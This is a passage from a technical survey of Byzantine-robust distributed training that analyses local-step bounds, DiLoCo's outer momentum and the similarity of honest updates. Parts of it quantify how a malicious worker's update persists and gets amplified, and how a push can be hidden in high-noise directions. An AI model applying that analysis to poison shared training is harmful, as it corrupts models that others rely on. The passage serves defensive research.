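Both theorems make similar assumptions and have the learning rate shrink as H grows, so neither the assumptions nor the learning rate explains why the bounds move in opposite directions. The bounds don't strictly contradict each other, because both are upper limits, and an upper limit that rises with H doesn't prove that the error rises. The difference comes from two steps in Data and Diggavi's proof, each of which loosens the bound by a factor of H.

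Data and Diggavi bounded the noise in a sum of H gradients with an inequality that holds for any H vectors, including vectors that all point the same way. This gives a squared error of H²σ². But each local step uses a fresh random batch, so the errors mostly cancel and their squared sum grows only like Hσ². Allouah and colleagues kept this cancellation by adding up the noise one step at a time.

The other is how the proof compares a round's error with its progress. The server applies its robust rule once per round, so the rule's error enters the proof once per round. Data and Diggavi compare that error with the progress of the last local step alone, whereas Allouah and colleagues compare it with the whole round's progress, which is about H times as large.

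These two steps explain the whole gap between the bounds. If the noise in the 2024 bound didn't cancel, σ²/H + ζ² would become σ² + ζ². Comparing the error with the progress from one step instead of H steps would then multiply this by H, giving the 2020 bound, H(σ² + ζ²). Where both theorems apply, the 2024 bound is tighter, and local steps reduce the worst-case error that malicious workers can cause.

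### Spread per round and per step

The sharper bound rests on a calculation of the honest spread. Allouah and colleagues proved that the mean squared spread at the end of a round is at most 3Hη²σ² + 18H²η²ζ², which has the same form as the drift bound given earlier. Without the constants, the typical distance between an honest update and the honest average is

η√(Hσ² + H²ζ²).

Dividing by ηH gives the spread per local step, which also indicates how large the spread is relative to the useful part of the update. With σ = 10, ζ = 1 and, to keep the numbers simple, η = 1, the results are:

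| H | Noise part, per round | Data part, per round | Total spread per round | Spread per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 56 | 2.2 |
| 500 | 224 | 500 | 548 | 1.1 |

The spread is the square root of the sum of the squares of its two parts, noise and differences in data. Noise accounts for almost all of the spread at H = 1, but differences in data contribute more by H = 500.

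Squaring the last column gives about 101, 5 and 1.2, the values of the 2024 bound in the first table, so the theorem is about spread per step. A defender who looks at single rounds sees the opposite trend, because the spread among honest updates, which can hide a malicious one, is 55 times as large at H = 500 as at H = 1.

Which measure matters depends on how long the attacker stays. Suppose a malicious worker can push the shared weights by one honest spread per round, always in the same direction, over 1,000 local steps of training. At H = 1 there are 1,000 rounds, and the worker can push the weights a total distance of about 10,000, or about 10 per round. At H = 500 there are two rounds, and the total is about 1,100, or about 550 per round. Raising H therefore removes most of the influence of an attacker that is present throughout, but greatly increases the influence of one that gets only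 a single round.

The benefit of a larger H is also limited. Noise and differences in data contribute equally to the spread when H = σ²/ζ², which is 100 here. Raising H from 1 to 100 cuts the spread per step from 10 to 1.4, but raising H further to 500 only cuts the spread to 1.1, and no value of H can bring it below 1. If all workers drew from the same data, ζ would be zero and the spread per step would keep falling as H grew, to about 0.45 at H = 500.

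### What local steps cannot remove

A small example shows why differences between workers' data limit how close the server can get to the right answer. Eight workers train a model with one weight. Seven of them behave as if their loss were lowest at 0, and the eighth as if its loss were lowest at 1. If the eighth worker is malicious, the right answer is 0. But if the eighth is honest and one of the other seven is malicious, the honest workers' average loss is lowest at 1/7. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so in one of them it must end up at least 1/14 away from the right answer. Changing H or keeping a record of past rounds doesn't help.

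Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, worked out how large this unavoidable error is for training with H = 1. They allowed the differences between workers to grow with the gradient, at a rate B, on top of a fixed part ζ. For robust rules with a given c, they proved that the error from differences in data is of the order

cζ²/(1 − cB²)

and that no sharper analysis can remove it. They also cite a proof that with f malicious workers among k, no rule can have a c below f/(k − 2f). For one malicious worker in eight, the smallest possible c is 1/6, so the error is of the order ζ²/6 when B = 0 and ζ²/5 when B = 1. With two malicious workers it rises to ζ²/2 and ζ². With three and B = 1, cB² exceeds 1 and the guarantee fails altogether.

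Ruan and colleagues showed that the noise part of the error, by contrast, is unavoidable for plain robust SGD but disappears with worker momentum, so momentum reduces the same part of the error as a larger H does. Allouah and colleagues left momentum out because a phone may take part in too few rounds to build up a useful average. A cluster that takes part in every round doesn't have that problem.

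### The price of a small learning rate

The favorable result requires an inner learning rate η of at most 1/(16LH). A worker moves about ηH times the length of its gradient during a round, so under this limit, ignoring noise, the gradient can change by only about a sixteenth of its length. The worker's H gradients are then almost repeated measurements of a single gradient, and their average is more accurate than any one of them.

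A large outer learning rate can't make up for the small steps, because the theorem also limits the product of the inner and outer rates to 1/(36LH). In the two-worker example from the first section, L is 1 and H is 10, so with an outer rate of 1 the inner rate could be at most about 0.003, compared with the 0.1 used there.

If the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/H, the spread per round falls too. In the table above, it would be 10, 2.2 and 1.1 instead of 10, 56 and 548. But the workers then travel no farther in a round of 500 steps than in a round of one. At the largest learning rate the theorem permits, the part of its bound that reflects how much training remains is

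180LΔ/T,

where Δ is how far the loss starts above its minimum and T is the number of rounds. H has dropped out. Each round is roughly one step of data-parallel training with a batch H times as large, and the gain in robustness is the gain from a larger batch. But the usual purpose of local steps is to need fewer rounds.

For that, the learning rate has to stay higher than the theorem permits. Two other terms in the theorem indicate what happens then:

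(10/3)η²L²(H − 1)σ² + (40/3)η²L²H(H − 1)ζ².

They measure the harm from drift and would exist even if every worker were honest. If η falls like 1/H, they stay small and vanish as longer runs use lower learning rates, but if η stays fixed, they grow with H as quickly as the drift bound does. The next table uses σ = 10, ζ = 1, L = 1, an outer learning rate of 1 and c = 1/6.

| H | Error from malicious workers | Drift terms if η = 1/(36H) | Drift terms if η = 1/36 |
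|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,915 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 275 | 0.02 | 12 |
| 500 | 171 | 0.01 | 2,695 |

With a fixed learning rate, going from 1 to 25 local steps still helps, but at 500 the drift terms cancel nearly all of the gain. Even this comparison is only a guide to how the terms scale, because the theorem doesn't hold for the last two entries in the final column, and the error from malicious workers could also be larger there.

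The worst case is far worse because the loss can curve downward, and local steps then push workers apart. Each step can multiply the gap between two workers by as much as 1 + ηL. Over 500 steps, this compounds to a factor of about 1.03 at the reduced rate and almost 900,000 at the fixed rate. Real training is unlikely to follow such a path for a whole round, but a proof that covers every smooth loss has to allow for it.

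### Tests with 5 to 35 local steps

Allouah and colleagues also tested the effect of H with 150 workers. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, 30 workers were malicious and the honest ones held different data. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, 15 were malicious and the data was spread evenly. The server drew 26 workers per round for FEMNIST and 29 for CIFAR-10. The server then replaced each update with an average of its nearest neighbors and took a trimmed mean of the results.

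They ran each task with H between 5 and 35 and set the inner learning rate to 1/H. The malicious workers used four attacks. In sign flipping and "fall of empires", they sent updates that pointed against honest training. In the third attack, they used the small shifts of Baruch and colleagues. In "mimic", they copied an honest worker so that its data counted too heavily. Against the stronger attacks, accuracy improved as H grew, consistent with the theorem.

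This supports the theorem, but the comparison favors large H. Every H was run for the same number of rounds, 500 on FEMNIST and 1,500 on CIFAR-10, so workers with H = 35 computed seven times as many gradients as workers with H = 5. Some of the improvement might have appeared with no attacker present, because less noisy updates also help honest training.

The FEMNIST test also fell outside the theorem's guarantee. With a fifth of the workers malicious, the formula for a safe sample size requires 57 workers per round, but the server sampled only 26. All four attacks were designed to lower overall accuracy, not to plant a backdoor.

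### From 35 steps to 500

DiLoCo typically uses H = 500, about 14 times the largest value in these experiments, and doesn't reduce the inner learning rate in proportion to H. That puts it closer to the last column of the drift table than to the conditions of the theorem. How close depends on L and the learning rate, and a worst-case L may not represent the region of weights a language model passes through.

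Both proofs also assume plain SGD, while DiLoCo's inner optimizer is AdamW. Under SGD, the noise in a worker's update is η times the sum of the noise in its gradients. AdamW divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's recent gradients have been. A weight with small, noisy gradients can therefore move as far as one with large, consistent gradients, so σ² no longer determines how far honest updates spread. Neither theorem covers DiLoCo's outer momentum.

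This doesn't mean that 500 local steps favor the attacker. If the workers draw from similar data, ζ is small, and the noise averaging that drives the favorable result could continue well past 35 steps. Only measurements of real DiLoCo updates can establish whether it does with AdamW at a full learning rate.

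## DiLoCo in 2023: hundreds of local steps and outer momentum

Federated averaging applies each round's average update once. DiLoCo also keeps a running sum of past averages and applies part of it again in every later round. This outer momentum helped make 500 local steps per round workable for language models, but it also lets a malicious update keep moving the model long after the round it arrived in.

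### From slow momentum to DiLoCo

The worker momentum of 2020 combines each worker's own gradients over time, while outer momentum combines the averaged pseudo-gradients once per round. The outer optimizer keeps a decaying sum of past averages in a buffer and uses it to update the model, rather than relying only on the latest average.

*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* traces the idea of treating local weight changes as a gradient back to research on speech recognition and on meta-learning, which trains models to learn new tasks quickly. One speech method from 2016, block-wise model update filtering, already had a momentum buffer that changed only when the workers synchronized.

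*Lookahead Optimizer* (2019) introduced a related method for a single machine. The method keeps a fast and a slow copy of the weights. The fast copy takes several ordinary steps, the slow copy moves part of the way toward it, and the fast copy restarts from the slow copy's new position. This amounts to one worker with an outer learning rate below 1 and no outer momentum.

In *SlowMo*, Wang, Tantia and colleagues (2019) combined these methods in one framework and tested it on 32 servers with eight graphics processors each. On ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, local SGD with H = 12 reached 69.9 percent accuracy. Outer momentum raised this to 73.2 percent without any extra communication, while data-parallel training reached 76.0 percent. On English-to-German translation, outer momentum closed almost the whole gap. Going beyond 12 local steps made local SGD significantly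 worse on both tasks.

Huo, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Faster On-Device Training Using New Federated Momentum Algorithm*, rewrote federated averaging as a gradient step and added Nesterov momentum, which DiLoCo later adopted. The same year, Reddi and colleagues published a framework that allowed any gradient-based optimizer in the outer loop, including adaptive ones such as Adam.

Earlier work had not made long rounds look promising for large models. In *Trade-offs of Local SGD at Scale*, Gonzalez Ortiz, Frankle and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on ImageNet with 8 to 64 workers and 2, 4 or 8 local steps per round (H). DiLoCo, two years later, used about 60 times the largest of these values. Accuracy fell whenever they added workers or local steps, and the drop depended mainly on the product of the two. Data-parallel training did not lose accuracy as the number of workers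 grew. Starting with data-parallel training and switching to local steps later reduced the drop, as did outer momentum, but the researchers still concluded that local SGD has trouble at scale.

### The algorithm

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, set out to train language models on several clusters with slow links between them. The name is short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Each of the k workers is a cluster with its own share of the training data. One round runs as follows:

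1. Each worker copies the current shared weights, θ.
2. The worker takes H = 500 steps with AdamW on batches from its own data.
3. It subtracts its final weights from θ and sends the result, its pseudo-gradient, to a server.
4. The server averages the k pseudo-gradients. The average is Δ. When the workers' data differ, those with more examples count for more.
5. The outer optimizer updates its momentum buffer, m ← 0.9m + Δ, and then the shared weights, θ ← θ − 0.7(Δ + 0.9m).
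6. The server sends the new θ to every worker, and the next round begins.

Step 5 shows Nesterov momentum as the PyTorch library implements it, with an outer learning rate of 0.7 and an outer momentum of 0.9. The buffer starts at zero. Ordinary momentum would subtract 0.7m, where m weights the newest average by 1 and the old buffer by 0.9. Nesterov momentum weights them by 1.9 and 0.81 instead, so it reacts faster to new information.

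Each worker keeps its own AdamW running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and carries them from one round to the next without sharing them. Douillard and colleagues also tried synchronizing these averages, which tripled the traffic and brought no significant improvement. Because the averages stay local, someone who wants to repeat a worker's round exactly needs that worker's averages from the start of the round, as well as the shared weights and the worker's data.

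Several older methods are special cases of the algorithm:

| Settings | Result |
|---|---|
| Outer optimizer is SGD with learning rate 1 | Federated averaging, with AdamW inside |
| Same, but with a single round | One merge of separately trained models at the end |
| H = 1, with SGD inside and outside | Data-parallel training |
| One worker, no outer momentum | Lookahead |

### The 2023 results

Douillard and colleagues trained transformer language models with 60 million to 400 million weights on C4, a collection of web text. In the main experiment, they first trained a model with 150 million weights conventionally for 24,000 steps. Eight workers then continued from there for 128 rounds of 500 steps. The researchers had clustered the dataset by content, so each worker trained on a different kind of text.

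They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word). Lower is better.

| Method | Data and computation | Running time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data-parallel training, 8× batch | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 workers | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One worker, 8× as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat data-parallel training while communicating 500 times less often. This doesn't show that local steps are better than frequent exchanges, because the data-parallel baseline had no outer optimizer. *SNOO* (Kallusky, Rao and colleagues, 2025) later found that DiLoCo does best with a single worker, and that its advantage over AdamW comes mainly from applying Nesterov momentum to the pseudo-gradients. The 2023 experiments had already shown that the outer step helps even with one worker.

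Increasing H from 50 to 1,000 local steps raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent and cut communication by a factor of 20. Douillard and colleagues tested values up to 2,000 and chose 500 as a compromise between perplexity and communication. Going from 8 workers to 64 improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96, although the larger group processed eight times as much text. Differences in the workers' data barely affected the final result, and starting from random weights instead of a pretrained model raised perplexity by about 0.1.

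These results contrast sharply with those of Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, but the experiments differ in task, architecture, and inner and outer optimizers, so comparing them doesn't show why. The outer optimizer clearly mattered, since plain SGD and Adam both performed poorly in the outer loop, and Adam was unstable. Douillard and colleagues suspected that Nesterov's correction is especially useful when each pseudo-gradient spans hundreds of steps. They also cautioned that the best language models of the time were about a thousand times larger than theirs.

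### Missing updates and malicious updates

In another test, the researchers simulated an unreliable network by dropping each worker's update with a probability of 10, 30 or 50 percent. Perplexity spiked more often as the probability rose, but even with half of all updates missing and different data on each worker, it ended only 2.1 percent higher than with perfect communication.

DiLoCo's tolerance of missing updates doesn't extend to malicious ones. When updates go missing at random, the ones that arrive still point in the right direction on average. But an attacker chooses the direction of a malicious update, and model replacement needed only one such update. No experiment in the DiLoCo paper included a malicious worker.

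The test suggests that a defender can reject some honest updates by mistake without doing much harm. Losing half of them at random worsened the result by about 2 percent, so a filter with a moderate rate of false alarms may be acceptable. A real filter would do more harm than the random losses in this test, partly because it can reject the same unusual data every time, as Krum did with the Southwest planes. Also, a DiLoCo worker whose update went missing kept training from its own weights, so its next successful update could still include the earlier work. A server that rejected an update as suspicious would presumably make the worker restart from the shared weights and lose that work.

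### How long one bad update lasts

Suppose one of the k workers sends an update d, and the server averages it with the rest. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) notes that PyTorch's version of the outer step is linear in the averaged pseudo-gradient. The effects of different updates therefore add, so we can follow d/k through the momentum buffer on its own.

In its own round, d/k enters both Δ and the buffer. It moves the shared weights by

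0.7 × (1 + 0.9) × d/k = 1.33 d/k.

One round later, the buffer still holds 0.9 d/k, which moves the weights by another 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × d/k = 0.567 d/k. Each round after that adds 0.9 times as much as the one before. Together, the rounds after the update's arrival add 0.567/(1 − 0.9) = 5.67 d/k, or about 81 percent of the total movement of 7 d/k.

With outer learning rate ν and outer momentum μ, the movement is ν(1 + μ)d/k in the first round and ν/(1 − μ) × d/k in total. Ordinary momentum gives the same total but a smaller first-round movement, 0.7 d/k at DiLoCo's settings.

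In plain federated averaging with k workers, one worker's update d moves the weights by d/k once and has no further direct effect. With eight workers, that is an eighth of the update's length, while under DiLoCo the same update eventually moves the model by seven eighths of its length. If each update is clipped to norm C, one attacker among eight can therefore move the model by up to 7C/8 per update under DiLoCo, compared with C/8 under federated averaging.

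Outer momentum amplifies honest updates by the same factor as malicious ones, so it doesn't increase the attacker's share of the total movement. But it delays most of the movement to later rounds. If the server tests the model on held-out text right after each round, the test reflects only 19 percent of the movement that a bad update will eventually cause. An update that arrives in the last round moves the model by at most 1.33 d/k.

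An update's contribution to the momentum buffer halves about every 6.6 rounds, because 0.9 to the power of 6.6 is about 0.5. That is about 3,300 local steps per worker at H = 500, and would be about 330 at H = 50. Raising H doesn't change the factor of 7, but it makes each update's contribution last for more local steps.

Honest pseudo-gradients also got shorter over the run, because Douillard and colleagues reduced the inner learning rate as training went on. A clipping limit that fits honest updates early in the run would therefore let an attacker send longer updates, relative to honest ones, near the end, unless the limit shrank too.

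### When honest training pushes back

The total of 7 d/k assumes that nothing corrects the bad update. But honest workers start their next round from the displaced weights, and if the displacement raises the loss on their data, their local steps will partly undo it. Suppose the honest workers' average pseudo-gradient points back toward the right weights and is a tenth as long as the displacement. The next table shows the displacement from a single bad update with and without this correction, in units of d/k.

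| Rounds after the update | Federated averaging, no correction | DiLoCo, no correction | Federated averaging, 10% correction | DiLoCo, 10% correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.87 | 0.73 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 5.02 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 5.83 | 0.21 | −0.68 |

When the honest workers correct the displacement, it peaks at about 2 d/k under DiLoCo instead of 7 d/k. The momentum buffer also accumulates their corrections, so the weights overshoot the right value before they settle. Under federated averaging, the weights return without overshooting.

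The columns without correction are more relevant to backdoors that honest data doesn't correct, such as the edge-case backdoors of 2020. Moving the weights seven times as far does not necessarily make a backdoor seven times as strong, so experiments are needed to measure how much outer momentum strengthens a backdoor in a real network.

### Removing an update afterward

If the server detects that d was malicious just after applying it, it has to move the weights back by 1.33 d/k and also subtract d/k from the momentum buffer, which would otherwise move the weights by another 5.67 d/k over later rounds. If it detects this n rounds later, it has to subtract 0.9ⁿ d/k from the buffer and, from the weights, all the movement d has caused so far.

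Even this is an incomplete repair, because the honest workers have meanwhile trained from displaced weights and sent different updates than they otherwise would have. A complete repair requires restoring the shared weights, the momentum buffer and the workers' AdamW averages from copies saved before the bad round, then rerunning every round since. After ten rounds, that means 5,000 local steps per worker. Restoring the old weights but keeping the current buffer would bring back part of the bad update.

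Another option is to set the buffer to zero, which stops the update's direct effect on later rounds but also discards the honest momentum. Topollai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Outer-Momentum Restarting in High-Dimensional Two-Phase Optimization*, tested regular resets as a way to stabilize training. They trained a language model with 150 million weights on two workers, and at H = 512, resetting the buffer every three rounds preserved the best perplexity. They did not test malicious workers. With DiLoCo's settings, such a schedule would cap the direct effect of one update at 1.33 + 0.57 + 0.51 = 2.41 d/k. Honest updates would lose the same later contributions, so resets would limit how long a malicious update has a direct effect without reducing the attacker's share.

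Lower momentum also makes the buffer decay faster. In one run with 300 million weights, Kallusky and colleagues used H = 100, an outer learning rate of 0.8 and a momentum of 0.75, and reached AdamW's final loss in 78 percent as many steps. That run used a single worker. With k workers, the same settings would move the weights by 1.4 d/k in the first round and 3.2 d/k in total, and the buffer would halve in about 240 local steps instead of 3,300. Dropping outer momentum altogether would take more computation. In larger tests, Kallusky and colleagues estimated that AdamW alone needed 1.5 to 2.5 times as much to reach the same quality.

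### Why Nesterov momentum works in the outer loop

*High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (Agarwala, 2026) analyzes the inner and outer loops on linear regression, where the loss is a bowl that is steeper in some directions than in others. A round of local steps can remove nearly all of the remaining error in a steep direction but very little in a flat one. The local steps affect the outer optimizer only through s, the fraction of the remaining error they remove in each direction.

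Ordinary momentum wastes much of the progress in steep directions. With a momentum of 0.9, the error there oscillates and shrinks by a factor of √0.9 per round, or about 5 percent, even if the local steps alone would have removed all of it. With Nesterov momentum and DiLoCo's settings, Agarwala's formula gives a factor of

√(0.9 × (1 − 0.7s)).

For s = 1 this is 0.52, so almost half of the error disappears each round. For s = 0.1, the value in the table above, it is 0.91. A malicious push should therefore fade quickly in directions where honest training is effective and slowly in flat ones, and it doesn't fade where s is zero.

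In 2025, Khaled and colleagues found that, for convex losses and workers with identical data, an outer learning rate above 1 can make up for an inner learning rate that is too small, but not for one that is too large. Outer momentum has a similar effect because it raises the effective outer rate. DiLoCo's effective outer rate is 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7, which is also the factor by which DiLoCo amplifies an update.

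Their theorem without momentum also clarifies the learning-rate problem from the previous section. With an outer rate of exactly 1, the inner rate η can be as large as 1/(4L), whatever H is. With an outer rate γ above 1, the condition becomes

ηL(1 + (γ − 1)H) ≤ 1/4.

For γ = 2 and H = 500, the inner learning rate can be at most about 1/(2,000L). A guarantee for honest training can therefore allow long rounds at a full learning rate, at least on convex losses, but only if the outer step is not large. The 2024 theorem's guarantee against malicious workers required small inner steps whatever the size of the outer step.

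### When outer momentum becomes unstable

High momentum makes training more fragile. In experiments by Topollai and colleagues, large momentum values led to clear failures, especially at longer communication intervals, and resetting the momentum buffer every few rounds removed most of them. In *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026), DiLoCo's standard outer settings also diverged when updates arrived several rounds out of date. Removing the momentum prevented this for models with 10 million and 1 billion weights.

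Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) explained part of this fragility in *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients*. The noise in the pseudo-gradient grows with the error left from earlier rounds. The average error over many possible runs can then shrink toward zero while the average squared error grows without limit. Someone who ignored the noise would wrongly conclude that such a run is stable.

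For quadratic losses and small outer learning rates, their stability condition is approximately

νκ / ((1 − μ)k) < 1,

where κ measures the noise in one worker's pseudo-gradient. DiLoCo's ν/(1 − μ) of 7 appears here once more. Without momentum, the same outer learning rate would give 0.7, so at DiLoCo's settings the outer loop tolerates only about a tenth as much noise. An outer rate of 0.7 isn't especially small, so this is a rough guide.

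The effect of H depends on the batch size in the local steps. Above a certain batch size, the local steps are stable on their own, and making rounds longer eventually stabilizes the outer loop too. Below it, longer rounds eventually destabilize the outer loop, and the number of workers needed to average out the noise can grow exponentially with H. Sharma and colleagues saw both patterns in a small image classifier. As they increased H, disturbances shrank more with batches of 8 or 16 images and grew more with batches of 1 or 2. Tests on language models with 70 million to 1 billion weights largely agreed with the theory. The theory and experiments all used SGD for the local steps, so they don't directly cover DiLoCo with AdamW.

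The stability test tracks how a small difference between two copies of a run would develop if both used the same batches, and checks whether it has grown after 20 rounds. A small malicious push also creates such a difference, so a defender could use the same test to estimate how long the push would last. But the theory excludes directions in which no batch has any curvature, and the test starts from a difference that avoids them. A disturbance in those directions neither grows nor shrinks, so a change there could remain without honest data ever correcting it.

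The condition also implies a drawback to rejecting updates. If a server with eight workers discards four updates in a round, the noise term νκ/((1 − μ)k) doubles, which could make a run with high outer momentum exceed its limit. Douillard and colleagues saw spikes in perplexity when they dropped more updates, which is consistent with this, although their runs recovered.

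## What honest DiLoCo updates look like, 2023 to 2026

Krum, the median and direction-based filters judge a worker's update by comparing it with the others, so they depend on how much honest updates resemble one another. Researchers have measured that resemblance since 2023 in DiLoCo runs with no malicious workers, mainly to understand why training works with so few exchanges.

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two updates and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

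### Measurements from 2023 to 2025

In the original DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues found that the average similarity between eight workers' pseudo-gradients rose as H increased from 250 to 500 and 1,000. They suggested that in longer rounds the workers move in a similar general direction while the noise from individual batches averages out. Allouah and colleagues' favorable bound relies on the same effect, which apparently continues far beyond the 35 local steps they tested, even with AdamW at a full learning rate.

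When all workers drew from the same data distribution, the similarity between updates was almost the same for every pair of workers. When each worker had a different kind of text, similarity was lower and varied much more between pairs. Similarity also fell when the number of workers rose from four to eight. Toward the end of training, as the learning rate approached zero, similarity rose among workers with the same data distribution, while among workers with different data only the variation grew. Douillard and colleagues suspected that each worker in the second group was settling into a different nearby region of low loss.

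When workers trained on different data, the length of the average update fell in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of workers. Updates at right angles to each other would produce this pattern if each worker's update kept the same length as k grew. If the updates shared even a weak common direction, the average would eventually stop shrinking. For example, 64 updates of length r have an average of length 0.125r if they are at right angles, but 0.34r if each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.1.

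*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) reported even less agreement. Similarity started near 0.1, stayed near 0 for most of training and ended near −0.1. It was lower in larger models and, in every model, clearly higher in the first transformer layer than in later ones.

Khaled and colleagues measured similarity in 2025 with identically distributed data and models of 150 million to 1 billion weights. For the smallest model, with momentum in the outer optimizer, average similarity over the middle half of training fell from 0.3 with two workers to 0.1 with 16. They suggested that this drop may be one reason adding workers brings diminishing returns.

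The two 2025 papers don't specify H for their similarity figures, so the table gives the values from their main runs.

| | Workers | H | Model size | Similarity between workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues, 2023 | 8, with one comparison at 4 | 250, 500 and 1,000 | 150 million (main model) | Rises with H |
| Douillard and colleagues, 2025 | 2 in the main runs | 30 or 100 | 35 million to 4 billion | 0.1 early, 0 for most of training, −0.1 at the end |
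| Khaled and colleagues, 2025 | 2 to 16 | 50 or 500 | 150 million for the values given | 0.3 with 2 workers, 0.1 with 16 |

### Why the results may differ

The number of local steps is one likely reason. Under SGD, the noise in an update grows more slowly with H than the rest of it does. If g is the length of the gradient averaged over all workers, the expected similarity between two of them is roughly

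g²/(g² + σ²/H + ζ²).

Here are its values for g = 1 and σ = 10:

| H | Same data (ζ = 0) | Different data (ζ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

A run with H = 30 can therefore have much lower similarity than one with H = 500, even if nothing else differs. Similarity also depends on the stage of training. If g falls to 0.2 as the model improves, similarity with identical data drops to about 0.17 at H = 500 and 0.01 at H = 30. The formula is only a rough guide to DiLoCo, because AdamW rescales the gradients and g changes during a round.

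The experiments differed in other ways too. The 2023 runs normally started from a model already trained for 24,000 steps, while the 2025 Streaming DiLoCo runs started from random weights. Streaming DiLoCo used an outer learning rate of 0.4, compared with 0.7 in 2023, and its largest model was more than 25 times the size of the main 2023 model. Batch size could also matter, since smaller batches make each worker's update noisier.

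None of this fully explains the end of training, when similarity rose with identical data in 2023 but turned negative in Streaming DiLoCo. Independent noise can pull the average similarity down to zero but not below it. A consistently negative value suggests a lasting difference between the two workers, perhaps in their data or in the AdamW averages that each carries from round to round. In the first section's two-worker example, honest workers with different data also pulled in opposite directions near the minimum.

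The best evidence on the effect of local steps comes from the 2023 experiments that varied H and kept the other settings the same. It indicates that longer rounds make honest updates more similar in direction. The updates also get larger, so they can still be farther apart in absolute distance.

### Optimizers that bring workers closer together

The choice of inner optimizer can also affect how much workers agree. *MT-DAO* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) changes the momentum, the running average of gradients that workers use during local steps. With a typical setting of 0.9, a gradient loses half its weight in about seven steps, and 3 percent of the momentum from the start of the round remains after 32 local steps. MT-DAO uses a slow momentum with a setting such as 0.999, so a gradient takes about 690 steps to lose half its weight and 97 percent of the starting momentum remains after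 32 steps. Workers also average their momentum when they synchronize, so they begin the next round moving in nearly the same direction.

Iacob and colleagues trained models with 16 million to 720 million weights. With four workers, identically distributed data and H = 32, each worker's update had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the average update. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the average includes the worker's own update. If the updates have equal lengths, four updates at right angles to each other would score 0.5, and a score of 0.95 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.87 between two workers. Outer Nesterov momentum aligned workers better than plain averaging but less well than MT-DAO.

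If four honest updates of length r are at right angles to each other, each lies about 0.87r from their average. If each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the average, that distance falls to 0.31r, so a defense that compares workers could use a much tighter limit. But much of the agreement comes from the shared momentum, so a worker that repeated that momentum without training would also look well aligned. The server would also need to protect the averaged momentum, where a malicious contribution would take about 22 rounds of 32 steps to lose half its weight.

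MuLoCo, a 2025 method, uses Muon as DiLoCo's inner optimizer. Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that no single direction dominates. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the directions of MuLoCo workers' updates became more consistent as the number of workers grew.

Belilovsky and colleagues compared inner optimizers by how much the final loss rose above that of data-parallel training with the same optimizer. This measures the effect of separate training on loss, not how similar the updates are. All runs in the table used H = 30 and kept the total batch size fixed as the number of workers grew.

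| Inner optimizer | 178 million weights, 64 workers | 512 million weights, 96 workers |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | +11% | +12% |
| Muon | +8.5% | +7.7% |
| SOAP | +4.8% | +4.4% |
| SPlus | +3.1% | +2.1% |

For each weight matrix, SOAP and SPlus rotate the momentum into coordinates where its noise is less correlated, even out the size of the noise there, and rotate the result back. Under ideal conditions, this makes the noise equally strong in every direction, which is called whitening. AdamW evens out the noise for each weight but leaves the correlations between weights, so some combinations of weights can remain much noisier than others.

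An attacker can hide a larger push in a direction where the noise is larger. For example, if a total variance of 100 is spread evenly across 100 directions, the standard deviation is 1 in each. If one direction has half the total variance, its standard deviation is about 7, and a malicious push seven times as long would look normal there. Whitening could remove this advantage, although Belilovsky and colleagues didn't test it against attackers. Even if whitening evens out the noise at each step, the noise over a whole round may still be uneven because successive steps can be correlated.

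Their results also suggest that local steps aren't the main source of this loss penalty. With plain averaging and 64 workers, AdamW's loss was 9.6 percent above its data-parallel baseline at H = 1 and 11 percent above it at H = 30. Drift can't explain the gap at H = 1, because workers don't drift when they average after every step. But each worker had only four text sequences per batch, and AdamW rescaled each noisy gradient before averaging. For a defender, the batch size and inner optimizer may therefore matter as much as H.

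### Eight updates at right angles

The near-zero similarity in Streaming DiLoCo and the 1/√k scaling from 2023 both suggest a simple model in which honest updates have equal length r and are at right angles to one another. Any two updates are then 1.41r apart, and the average of eight workers' updates has length 0.35r. Each update has a cosine of 0.35 with that average only because the average includes it, and its cosine with the average of the other seven is zero.

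A malicious update of length r that is at right angles to the others fits this pattern exactly, so its length, angles and distances don't distinguish it from an honest one.

The next table shows what changes if honest workers have more in common. Distances and lengths are in units of r.

| Similarity between workers | Distance between two updates | Length of the average | Cosine with the average of the other seven |
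|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.34 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Workers' updates can be at right angles to one another and still all be useful, because each worker may have learned something different that lowers the loss. A defense that treats disagreement between updates as noise or as evidence of an attack may therefore discard much of what the workers have learned.

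### Selection by distance

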